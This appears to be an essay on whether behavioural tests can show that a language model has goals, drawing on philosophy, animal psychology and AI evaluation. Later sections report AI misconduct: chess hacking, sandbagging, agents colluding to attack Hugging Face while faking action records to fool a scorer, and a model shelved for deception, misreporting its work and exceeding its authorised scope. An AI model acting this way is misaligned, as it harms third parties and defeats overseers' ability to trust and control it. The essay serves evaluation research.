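The tools that read a model's activations are still unreliable, and researchers need behavioural tests to check them. Even so, there is a well-known argument that no amount of behaviour can show that a system is an agent:

1. A system is an agent only if a goal causes its behaviour.
2. Different causes can produce the same behaviour.
3. Therefore, behaviour alone can't establish that a system is an agent.

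The first premise applies Davidson's view of reasons to goals. His example of a driver who may raise an arm to signal or only to stretch illustrates the second. Someone who accepts the conclusion will treat a high behavioural score as a hint of agency at best, and wait for evidence from inside the model before attributing agency to it.

Whether behaviour alone can establish agency depends on what "establish" means. If it means proving beyond all possible doubt, behaviour can't establish agency in a language model, but it can't in people either, and hardly anyone has examined a friend's brain. If it means making agency much more probable than the alternatives, behaviour may be enough. A doctor who never sees the bacteria can be fairly sure that an infection is bacterial if it clears up with an antibiotic and returns when the patient stops taking it. For a language model, we need to know which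 other causes could realistically produce its behaviour, and whether a test could rule them out.

### A machine that answers from a table

The philosopher Ned Block described the most extreme case of the second premise in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined programmers who write out every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side always replies sensibly, and store them all in a machine. Each time a person types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types the next line. The machine would converse as sensibly as its programmers could, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster.

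The example works equally well for goals. Suppose the programmers wrote the machine's lines as if it were determined to sell the user a car. It would answer objections and return to the subject after every interruption, but nothing in the machine would rank a sale above any other outcome, because it only matches text.

Block argued that his lookup-table machine only had to be possible in principle. He was attacking a definition of intelligence, and a definition has to be right about every possible case. He was aware of the objection that nobody could build the machine. If the person talking to it has only 1,000 possible remarks to choose from at each turn and speaks 30 times, the table needs replies for 10^90 different sequences of remarks, and the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms.

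That answer is fair, but testers want to know what caused a real system's behaviour, not how to define agency, so they can ignore causes that no real system could have. A language model that replies well in a huge variety of new situations must compute its replies from something far more compact than a lookup table.

However, a compact mechanism may be a set of habits, or a tendency to continue whatever pattern the transcript contains, rather than a goal. A lookup table is also feasible if the test is small. A test with 500 fixed questions needs only 500 entries, and a model that saw the answers in training might have memorised them. The reply that a table would be too large is therefore stronger for long and varied tests than for a score from one narrow task.

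Shkolnikov describes a system in which one coin flip determines whether it writes that it will trade on insider information, and another determines whether it writes that it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the system writes that it will trade and conceal the trade, which looks like a plan to deceive. But the second flip doesn't depend on the first. Repeated runs would reveal this, because the system would write that it won't admit what it did just as often when it had nothing to hide.

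Repeating the test would be less informative if both coins were so biased that the system nearly always announced a trade and a cover-up. A tester would then have to change the situation, for example by making concealment pointless, and see whether the announcements changed. So the second premise holds for any fixed set of observations, but it is much less of an obstacle for a tester who can keep changing the conditions.

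### Goals as patterns in behaviour

Interpretationists such as Dennett reject the first premise. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) explain in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that, on this view, attitudes such as beliefs and desires don't require any particular kind of internal state.

Lederman and Mahowald apply interpretationism to a puzzle about language models. A model can invent a name for something new and go on to use the name, which can't have got its meaning from earlier human text. This is hard to explain if a model is like a library or a photocopier, which passes on what people have written without meaning anything by it. It can be explained if the model intended to name the thing, and interpretationists are free to say that it did. Lederman and Mahowald stress that having that intention wouldn't make the model conscious or intelligent, because on the interpretationist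 view even very simple creatures can have attitudes.

Interpretationism still requires much more than a high score on one test. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes interpretationism and a related view, dispositionalism, as making beliefs and desires depend on how a system is disposed to act. A dispositionalist has to check whether a system's dispositions, taken together, are those of a being that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires. One of the paper's examples is a character run by a language model in a simulated town. The character's starting description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party.

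Counting the invitations this character sends would not be enough to show that it wants a party, because it might invite everyone it meets simply because its description mentions one. An interpretationist would also want to know what it does if the venue closes, the guests can't come on that date, or someone else has already organised everything. The goal has to predict the character's behaviour in most of these cases, and do so better than a simpler description, such as "it mentions the party to everyone".

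Some philosophers think interpretationism attributes mental states too readily. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects that it attributes them to artificial systems that don't have them. Block's machine is a difficult case because interpretationists seem to have to say that it wants to sell the car. They can accept that conclusion and point out that no such machine will exist. They can also require the behaviour to come from the right kind of process, but then internal evidence becomes relevant.

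In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers avoids the dispute by describing models as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as showing that belief, whether or not the belief is real. Chalmers also argues that the quasi-agent is a virtual entity tied to the memory of a single conversation, rather than the abstract model. If so, a score averaged over 30 separate runs describes 30 quasi-agents as a group, and a stable average wouldn't show that any one of them keeps to its goal for long.

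### Reading goals from internal states

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers sets out a programme for reading a system's propositional attitudes, such as beliefs and desires, from its internal workings. Knowing which concepts are active is not enough. A system in which the concept of an earthquake is active may believe that one has happened or may want to cause one, and the difference matters a great deal for safety.

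Chalmers's aim is a "thought log", a running record of what a system believes and wants. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement that a certain queen move has an 80% chance of leading to a win, and then the goal of making that move. Chalmers thinks such a log is more realistic for AI than for people, because researchers can know nearly everything about a model's computation.

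He contrasts two older projects for working out what a person believes and wants. David Lewis allowed the interpreter to use all the physical facts about the person, while Davidson allowed only facts about behaviour. Davidson held that reasons are causes but also that an interpreter can identify them from what a person does. So Davidson, the best-known source of the argument's first premise, didn't accept its conclusion. A view about what goals are doesn't by itself determine what evidence is needed to attribute them.

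Chalmers's programme also relies on behaviour to determine what an internal state represents, although he says that behaviour-only approaches have gradually fallen out of favour. One principle is that a state represents whatever it carries information about, so a state that becomes active in the presence of cats may represent cats. Another is that what a state represents depends on what it makes the system do. For desires, the classic version is roughly that a system wants an outcome if it acts in ways that would bring about that outcome were its beliefs true. To recognise an internal state as a goal, researchers would need to know how the system acts when it is in that state.

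So far, researchers have mostly applied these methods to facts. Chalmers describes an experiment in which they found where a model seemed to store the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and edited that part to place the tower in Rome. The edited model then advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, but when prompted about a tower in Rome, it didn't name the Eiffel Tower. If editing a simple fact gives such inconsistent results, editing a goal is likely to be harder still. Chalmers notes that the method doesn't yet apply to goals but might be extended to them.

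Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, also investigate both a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act. They consider internal evidence especially promising because we have less behavioural evidence about language models than about people, but perfect access to the models' internals. Researchers can therefore record every number in the computation, though they may not understand what the numbers mean.

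### Why internal evidence needs behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that researchers looking for beliefs and goals inside models often make the mistake of starting with a list of the typical features of a belief, desire or intention and then looking for an internal state that has them. Different mental states can share many of these features and differ only in how they respond to changes in the situation.

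A defence lawyer may accept that her client is innocent for the purposes of the trial without believing it. In court, her acceptance guides what she says and fits with her other claims, just as a belief would. We could tell the difference by changing the stakes, say by asking whether she would let the client look after her children. Friedman and Duede doubt that probes trained to separate true sentences from false ones can detect such differences, because belief differs from acceptance in how it varies from one context to another.

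Friedman and Duede raise a similar problem for intentions. When Claude plans to end a line of verse with one rhyming word, another possible rhyme may stay active and influence the line too. Other work has treated this as a sign that the model isn't committed to its plan in the way that people are to their intentions. Friedman and Duede reply that people often keep a backup plan in mind and carry out their first plan in a way that leaves the backup open. The second rhyme's influence therefore doesn't settle whether the model is committed to its plan in the way people are.

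Their main comparison is with neuroscience. Some fish produce weak electric fields to find their way in the dark. To avoid interference, they change their signals when they meet another such fish. Researchers mapped this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. They realised that prey produce much narrower signals only when they observed fish catching prey. When they applied narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism that the earlier method would have missed.

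Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to start with behaviour and to vary a model's training or standing instructions, its prompts, its tools and the conversation so far. They recommend severe tests, which a system would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis being tested were false. By this standard, the block test is a severe test of whether a model can build tall towers but a very weak test of whether it has an intrinsic goal of building them, because any capable model that follows instructions would pass.

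They also think many practical questions don't depend on whether a model has mental states at all. In an experiment they describe, researchers asked models for their views on issues such as a ban on single-use plastics, and gave them related choices, such as which kind of cutlery to use. After the models read about or debated the subject, both their stated views and their choices shifted. This matters to anyone deploying a model for long conversations, whether or not the stated views were real beliefs.

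Friedman and Duede make a good case that internal findings need behavioural evidence to support them, but this doesn't show that behaviour is enough on its own. The comparison between belief and acceptance is a reason to study a system in varied situations, where researchers can also record its activations. Internal evidence may distinguish two models that behave alike in every test, particularly if the models can recognise the tests.

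In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) start from what ChatGPT observably does and argue that it is a complete cognitive agent. According to Friedman and Duede, they also hold that mechanistic findings are neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting a model's mental states.

### Whether an objective measure is possible

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness has no objective measure, whether researchers look at behaviour or at internal states. If a goal is only a useful way to interpret behaviour, several interpretations may be equally valid, each predicting well in its own context. On their view, a score measures only how well a certain model of agents fits the system, not an underlying property of the system.

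Rajcic and Søgaard add that current measures treat an agent's environment as if nothing else in it had goals. Suppose two mice are looking for the same cheese, and the first sees the second walk away from it. The second may be bluffing, or it may just have a poor sense of smell. To tell which, the first mouse needs to estimate what the second expects it to do, which depends on what the second thinks the first expects. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that these calculations soon become impractical.

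This is a serious limitation for models that compete or cooperate with others. But a measurement can depend on a framework and still be objective. A train's speed depends on the reference point, but two people who use the same reference point will agree on the speed. Similarly, two testers who choose the same target variables and the same description of the environment will calculate the same MEG for a given policy. Rajcic and Søgaard therefore have good reason to reject a score presented simply as a model's goal-directedness, but much less reason to reject one reported with its assumptions.

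Rajcic and Søgaard don't dismiss behavioural scores as tools, but they would rather put models in realistic simulations with other agents and watch how the models behave over time. Researchers could then see how persistent the behaviour is and how it responds to norms or interventions, without deciding what goals the model has. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the results are useful only to the extent that the simulation resembles real use, and that real use may change.

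| Position | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|
| Goldstein and Levinstein | Internal representations, together with dispositions to act |
| Chalmers, on propositional attitudes | Internal states that carry the right information and affect behaviour in the right way |
| Interpretationism | Behaviour that the goal explains well across many situations |
| Friedman and Duede | Severe behavioural tests in varied contexts, with internal findings as a supplement |
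| Rajcic and Søgaard | Nothing could show a goal to be an objective property, but simulations can show how a system behaves |

### Changing the value of an outcome

Psychologists who study animals have a method for learning about the causes of behaviour without looking inside the animal. There are two main explanations for why a rat presses a lever for food. The rat may expect the lever to produce food that it wants, or past rewards may have made pressing a habit triggered by the sight of the lever. In ordinary training, both lead to the same behaviour.

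Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson separated the two explanations in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981). Their procedure, known as outcome devaluation, had three steps:

1. A rat learns to press a lever for one kind of food. It also gets a second kind of food regardless of what it does.
2. With no lever available, the rat eats one of the foods and then receives an injection that makes it feel sick. The researchers repeat this until it refuses that food. For some rats this is the food they worked for, and for others it is the free food.
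3. The lever returns but no longer delivers any food, and the researchers count the presses.

Rats that had developed an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed the lever less than rats with an aversion to the free food. Both groups had been sick, so sickness alone can't explain the difference. No rat had pressed the lever and received food it disliked, so the rats couldn't have learned to press less from that experience. They must have learned separately that the lever produced this food and that the food was now unpleasant, and then combined the two.

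Adams reported in 1982 that rats with much more training kept pressing the lever even after they had developed an aversion to the food. Their pressing had become a habit. A score based on how reliably a rat pressed before it developed the aversion couldn't have revealed this, and might well have ranked the habitual rats higher.

Heyes and Dickinson turned this into a general standard in *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990). For an action to be intentional, it must depend on a desire for the outcome and a belief that the action will bring it about. Researchers test for the desire by devaluing the outcome, and for the belief by changing what the action achieves. In one experiment Heyes and Dickinson discuss, a food bowl moved away from chicks at twice their speed when they approached, and followed them at twice their speed when they retreated. The chicks kept running after the bowl.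 Even walking up to food, which looks like clear goal pursuit, may not depend on a belief that walking will get the animal there.

These experiments are consistent with both premises of the original argument, but they still provide evidence about causes from behaviour by changing something that affects one possible cause and not the other. The inference also relies on background knowledge, since psychologists had good reasons to consider habits and expectations the main candidates in rats. For a language model, the list of candidates is longer and less certain.

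### A devaluation test for a language model

A similar test could work for a language model. Suppose developers train a model in a simulated game where opening a red box yields silver, while shells arrive regardless of what the model does. Both are worth points. They then make two copies of the model and, in a different game without boxes, train one to avoid silver and the other to avoid shells. Finally, they give each copy a closed red box, without mentioning what either item is worth or letting it see what is inside. The results below are hypothetical.

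| Copy trained to avoid silver opens the box | Copy trained to avoid shells opens the box | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time | 80% of the time | The choice depends on the value of silver |
| 80% | 80% | Habit, or failure to combine the two lessons |
| 20% | 20% | The extra training disrupted the behaviour in general |

To check that the extra training had worked, the developers would need to offer each copy silver directly, just as the rats were required to refuse the food when it was offered to them. They would also need to check that both copies could still state what the box contained. Without these checks, a model that kept opening the box might only have failed to retain one of the lessons. Even with them, the second result would be ambiguous, because models can state two facts correctly and still fail to combine them.

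It would be much easier to write in the prompt that silver is now worthless. A capable model would probably then leave the box closed, which would show that its choice depended on the stated value of the outcome. But this would only test whether the model pursues an assigned goal. To test for an intrinsic goal, the developers have to change the outcome's value in training and not mention it in the test prompt.

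A positive result wouldn't identify the model's ultimate goal either. The model may pursue silver only for the points, and points only because they led to approval in training. The developers could repeat the procedure with points instead of silver if they could change the value of points without changing everything else. The keys and chests experiment by Langosco and colleagues came close to this kind of test. Their agent kept collecting keys that had become useless, as a rat with a habit keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants.

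*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* also proposes intervention-based tests to distinguish the mere appearance of goals from mechanisms that store and stabilise information about them. Changing an outcome's value can show that information about it affects behaviour, but finding where a model stores that information would require internal evidence.

### Lessons from research on ape language

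Varied behavioural tests can also mislead researchers who don't plan for other explanations. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned to use 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Researchers found such examples exciting but rarely asked how often an impressive combination would occur by chance.

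The psychologist Herbert Terrace was initially enthusiastic about apes' use of sign language. He recorded every interaction between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and analysed the signs statistically. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. Decades earlier, a horse called Clever Hans had appeared to do arithmetic by stamping a hoof, but was responding to unintended cues from its trainer. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs repeatedly requesting an orange, with no recognisable grammar. Terrace's simpler explanation was that apes had learned to keep signing until they got what they wanted.

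Terrace reached this conclusion without internal evidence, by using better records and considering what else might explain the chimpanzee's signs. Summerfield and colleagues ask for similar improvements in research on scheming, where they find too many anecdotes and too few control conditions. In one study, models told to give wrong answers about dangerous subjects did so. The result fits deliberate underperformance, but also the less alarming explanation that models tend to follow instructions.

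Another study reported that models hacked the game when playing chess against a strong program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as support for the claim. But the study also counted unexpected moves as hacking, on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, so a model that played badly could count as hacking.

A frightening scenario can also affect how researchers interpret an ordinary result. When a prompt tells a model both to finish a task at all costs and to let itself be shut down, its wavering between the two can look like a survival instinct. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict in a harmless setting, such as one where a model has to recommend one dessert but is told that another is better. If the model wavers just as often there, conflicting instructions are enough to explain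 the result.

They are equally wary of describing models in mental terms without good evidence. A model that can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use doesn't necessarily know when it is being tested, just as a program that sorts photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes doesn't know whether its own computer is indoors.

These criticisms apply less to the scores of Everitt and colleagues, who ran each task many times and compared the results with random choices. But a random baseline rules out only luck. Nim's signs weren't random either, since they worked for getting oranges. Showing that they weren't sentences took a specific alternative explanation, just as Karim and Keon needed one to show that repeated measurements weren't a sign of thoroughness.

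## What a score can and cannot say about risk

A developer can decide whether to release a model without settling whether it is an agent. A program that copies a wrong dose into thousands of prescriptions does harm without wanting anything. So does a model that habitually picks option A, even when that option is dangerous. If the conditions stay the same, the developer can estimate the risk by counting how often things go wrong.

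A count of how often a model does something is a weaker guide to its future behaviour once conditions change. Suppose a model that buys supplies for a firm splits 2% of its large orders in two, which keeps each half below the amount that needs a manager's approval. If the firm gives it more orders of the same kind, it will probably split about 2% of those too, whatever the reason. But if the firm also lets it sign contracts, the reason matters. If it learned to split orders by copying old records, the habit may have no equivalent for contracts. If it splits orders to avoid waiting for approval, it may look for a way around approval for contracts too.

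Forecasts of how a model will behave in new conditions often rely on a hypothesis about its goals. Bellot and colleagues give one reason to attribute goals and beliefs to AI systems: doing so allows predictions about situations that nobody can test thoroughly. A goal-directedness score can improve such a forecast only to the extent that it makes one hypothesis about goals more probable than another.

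### How much a high score should change a forecast

A high score may only slightly raise the probability that a model has a persistent intrinsic goal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of every 1,000 models have such a goal and 90% of them score high. Suppose also that 60% of the models without one score high because they follow instructions diligently. Then 630 models score high, of which 90 have the goal, so a high score raises the probability from 10% to about 14%.

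A more discriminating test might give a high score to the same 90% of models with the goal but to only 10% of models without it.

| | First test | More discriminating test |
|---|---|---|
| High scores among 100 models with the goal | 90 | 90 |
| High scores among 900 models without it | 540 | 90 |
| Probability of the goal after a high score | 14% | 50% |
| Probability of the goal after a low score | 3% | 1% |

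How well the test discriminates matters more than how high the score is. A score of 0.99 is stronger evidence of an intrinsic goal than a score of 0.90 only if models with such a goal reach 0.99 more often than models without one. The block test probably discriminates no better than the first test. A model's intrinsic goal may have little to do with towers, and if models with and without such a goal both scored high 60% of the time, a high score would provide no information about the goal.

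Running more tests helps if their errors are independent. High scores on five independent tests like the first one would raise the probability from 10% to 46%. But if a diligent model without an intrinsic goal scores high on all five for the same reason, five high scores are hardly stronger evidence than one.

The starting probability matters too. Someone who starts with a 1% probability that a model has a persistent goal will reach only 8% after a high score on the more discriminating test, while someone who starts at 50% will reach 90%. Nobody can yet measure any of these numbers for language models, because researchers have too few known cases. A persistent goal may also be harmless, such as writing clear prose, so a 50% probability of one is not a 50% probability of harm.

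### What a clean record rules out

Testers can avoid hypotheses about goals by counting harmful acts directly. Suppose a model completes 1,000 independent runs without a harmful act. If its true rate of harmful runs were 0.3%, the chance of a clean record would be 0.997^1,000, or about 5%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.3%. This result is useful, but a rate of 0.3% would still mean about 3,000 harmful runs in a million similar tasks.

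The calculation also requires the runs to be independent. If the testers ran 20 scenarios 50 times each, and the model always behaved the same way in a given scenario, they would have only 20 observations. The limit would then be about 14% of scenarios.

An upper limit on a model's failure rate applies only to the conditions tested. Suppose the limit is 0.3%, and 1% of real use involves situations that the tests left out. The model might fail in every one of those situations, so its overall failure rate could be as high as about 1.3%. More runs of the same tests would reduce the 0.3% but not the extra 1%.

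Sampling from real work covers the right conditions better. For example, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks. No failures on that many independent tasks would put the failure rate below about 1 in 18,000, but only for work like OpenAI's.

### Whether scores predict later conduct

A test has predictive validity if its scores forecast some later outcome. A hiring test has it if applicants who score higher later do better at the job. To measure risk, a goal-directedness score would have to forecast how models later behave in other settings.

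Researchers could test whether a behavioural score predicts harm by scoring a few dozen models and then counting, say, unauthorised actions per 10,000 real tasks. The score would need to predict these actions better than capability alone does. This would be difficult to establish because more capable models tend to get longer tasks and more access, which gives them more opportunities to do harm. Developers also add safeguards after release, and they hold most of the records researchers would need.

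No published study appears to have made such a check for goal-directedness scores. Everitt and colleagues compared their scores only with other results from block tasks. Broader tests of alignment have a similar gap. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) scores models on 37 behaviours but leaves comparison with incident reports and user complaints to future work. In its data, self-preservation is the only behaviour that correlates negatively with the factor the others share, so an overall score may be a poor guide to self-preservation.

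It isn't clear whether a higher goal-directedness score should predict more harm or less. A careless model can do damage by leaving a job half finished. But Everitt and colleagues point out that many ethical principles require goal-directedness to be only partial, because the end doesn't justify all means. Their example is that making money is good, but not by fraud. A score based only on money earned would penalise a model for refusing to commit fraud.

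### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

Two cases from 2026 show how people judge risk in practice. In July, about 700 agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents in the test apart, but roughly 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. Most were copies of a research model that OpenAI described as highly persistent and did not intend to release. About 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

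Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI trying to find out why the agents had done it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents what they found.

The investigators concluded that most of the agents wanted to learn how the test would score them rather than to steal the answers, the more obvious motive. Many of the agents had tasks impossible to solve in the intended way. Within hours, some had found a method that produced the right answer to any task. They kept going because they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. They hoped Hugging Face's files would contain clues about how to fool the scorer.

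This belief was false because OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. An observer who knew that the agents wanted to pass, but not what they believed about the scorer, would have had little reason to expect the attack.

| Evidence of motive | What the investigators had | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long | AI agents did most of the reading |
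| Messages | More than 70,000 messages and files exchanged by the agents | They are hard to interpret out of context |
| Records of actions | The same transcripts | About 7% contain entries that the agents had faked, all apparently as small tests |
| Interviews | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | Their own investigation was still under way |

The investigators had an AI system label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. It labelled 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 as trying to help other agents. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels in detail. They relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol for their analysis, although copies of it had taken part in the attack, and they noticed that it often adopted the perspective of the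 agents it was reading about.

Written reasoning may also fail to show what caused an action, but there is some reason to trust it here. The agents worked hard to fake the records of their actions but made no apparent effort to alter their reasoning, and they seemed to act as if the scorer wouldn't read it. Their actions are also consistent with their written reasoning, since an agent whose only goal was the answer could have stopped once it had one.

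Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to collect information about the scorer for the others. This is hard to explain if each agent only wanted to pass its own task. But an OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have done this out of habit.

METR couldn't test these explanations on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. With access to the model, the investigators could have told new agents that nobody would check their transcripts and seen whether they still looked for information about the scorer. A forecast of future risk would depend heavily on how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, but the agreed scope left out both questions.

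The agents didn't need an intrinsic goal to carry out the attack, since they were pursuing the test's own objective, though by means its instructions ruled out. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Agents this persistent would probably have scored highly for pursuing the goal of passing by any means.

The case also shows that testing agents in isolation can miss a risk. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. Even a thousand runs in which isolated agents behaved well would have provided no evidence about how they would behave once they could recruit each other.

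### A model that OpenAI decided not to release

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and telling users about its work.

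According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, Jain said that the same model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task got hard. This is close to the goal-directedness that Everitt and colleagues try to measure. A model that gives up less often uses more of its ability, so this one might well have scored higher than the version before it, even though it was worse at respecting limits.

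One model is not enough to establish that the two changes had a common cause, and there is little public evidence. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but that the original news report didn't identify them. Still, the case is a clear reason not to treat a rise in effort as a rise in safety, or to use one number for both.

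It also shows that good results can quickly go out of date. OpenAI had found the earlier GPT-6 Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope, but the next version did not continue that trend.

### Why bad conduct is stronger evidence than good conduct

OpenAI could act in both cases without knowing why its models behaved as they did. After the attack on Hugging Face, it paused some of its training for two weeks while it improved isolation, network controls and monitoring. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted one on 28 August. Better isolation helps whether the agents meant to help each other or were only repeating a habit. The reason for their behaviour matters more for alignment training, which OpenAI also strengthened, because a developer has to know what went wrong to correct it.

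Harmful behaviour shows that a system will do harm in at least one set of conditions, but good behaviour would have to support the much broader claim that the system will behave well in all the conditions it is likely to meet.

Even in a single test, a harmful act can be much stronger evidence about a model's goals than a pass. Suppose that 10% of models have a dangerous goal, that these models act harmfully in 20% of tests, and that other models do so in 1%. One harmful act raises the probability of a dangerous goal from 10% to 69%, while one pass lowers it only to 8%. Ten independent passes would lower it to about 1%, so many passes can be reassuring, unless the dangerous models recognise the tests and behave well in them.

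Good conduct in a test is also less reassuring if it depends on the test's wording. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose harmful options under pressure, finds that they often avoid risky behaviour only when the signs of harm are explicit. A model that refuses to use a tool with an alarming name might use the same tool if it had a neutral name. The benchmark also finds that more capable models are not inherently safer under pressure, so a developer can't assume that a highly capable model will behave well.

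Bad conduct in a test isn't always a reason for alarm, because the prompt may all but instruct the model to misbehave, or the model may treat the scene as fiction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of misalignment or to benchmarks of models' tendencies. In a later progress report, METR (2026) explains that it relied more on real incidents and on cheating in its own tasks. It also considered what each company's training rewarded, the results of the companies' attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and cases where evidence of misalignment was notably absent. The case for caution is therefore strongest when the harm is real or the test closely resembles real work.

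### The case for relying on behavioural tests anyway

Defenders of behavioural tests can reply that nothing better is available. The tests work on any model that testers can run, even if its developer doesn't share the weights, and they allow direct comparisons between versions. Tools for inspecting a model's internals have so far added little in most audits. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of a set of tests, not a theory of the model's goals.

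Records of behaviour had given some warning of the attack on Hugging Face. METR had found in its assessment that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete hard tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated frequently on METR's software tasks. A few weeks later, agents given impossible tasks cheated on a huge scale.

This is one success, and it was noticed afterwards. The warning that agents tend to cheat on hard tasks was not enough to predict that hundreds of them would organise an attack on another company. One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack had come as a surprise.

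The reply is persuasive for behavioural tests in general, but it isn't a reason to prefer goal-directedness scores. A test of whether a model stays within its authorised scope measures conduct that can do harm, so a bad result matters whatever the model's goals are. A goal-directedness score is less direct, but it can still help with the risk from assigned goals, because it indicates how much of its ability a model would put into a harmful task it accepted. A low score gives little protection if a better prompt or scaffold would get the model to use the rest of its ability.

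Behavioural evidence can also be useful without identifying a single goal or prediction. Bellot and colleagues note that an observer who can rule out every unsafe choice has an important safety guarantee, even if several safe choices remain possible. This is realistic in conditions close to those already tested, but their theorems show that it soon fails as conditions change.

*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) recommends that testers keep the scaffold fixed, report the configuration they used, and state which claims about deployment their evidence supports. In its experiments, adding the same scaffold raised one model to the top of a measure and made no difference to another, so testers can't apply a standard adjustment for the scaffold to a result for the model alone. For the purchasing model, a tester might report that, with a certain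 prompt and set of tools, it split none of 1,000 large orders. This would put the rate below about 0.3% for similar orders, and the tester would add that nobody had yet tested the model on contracts.
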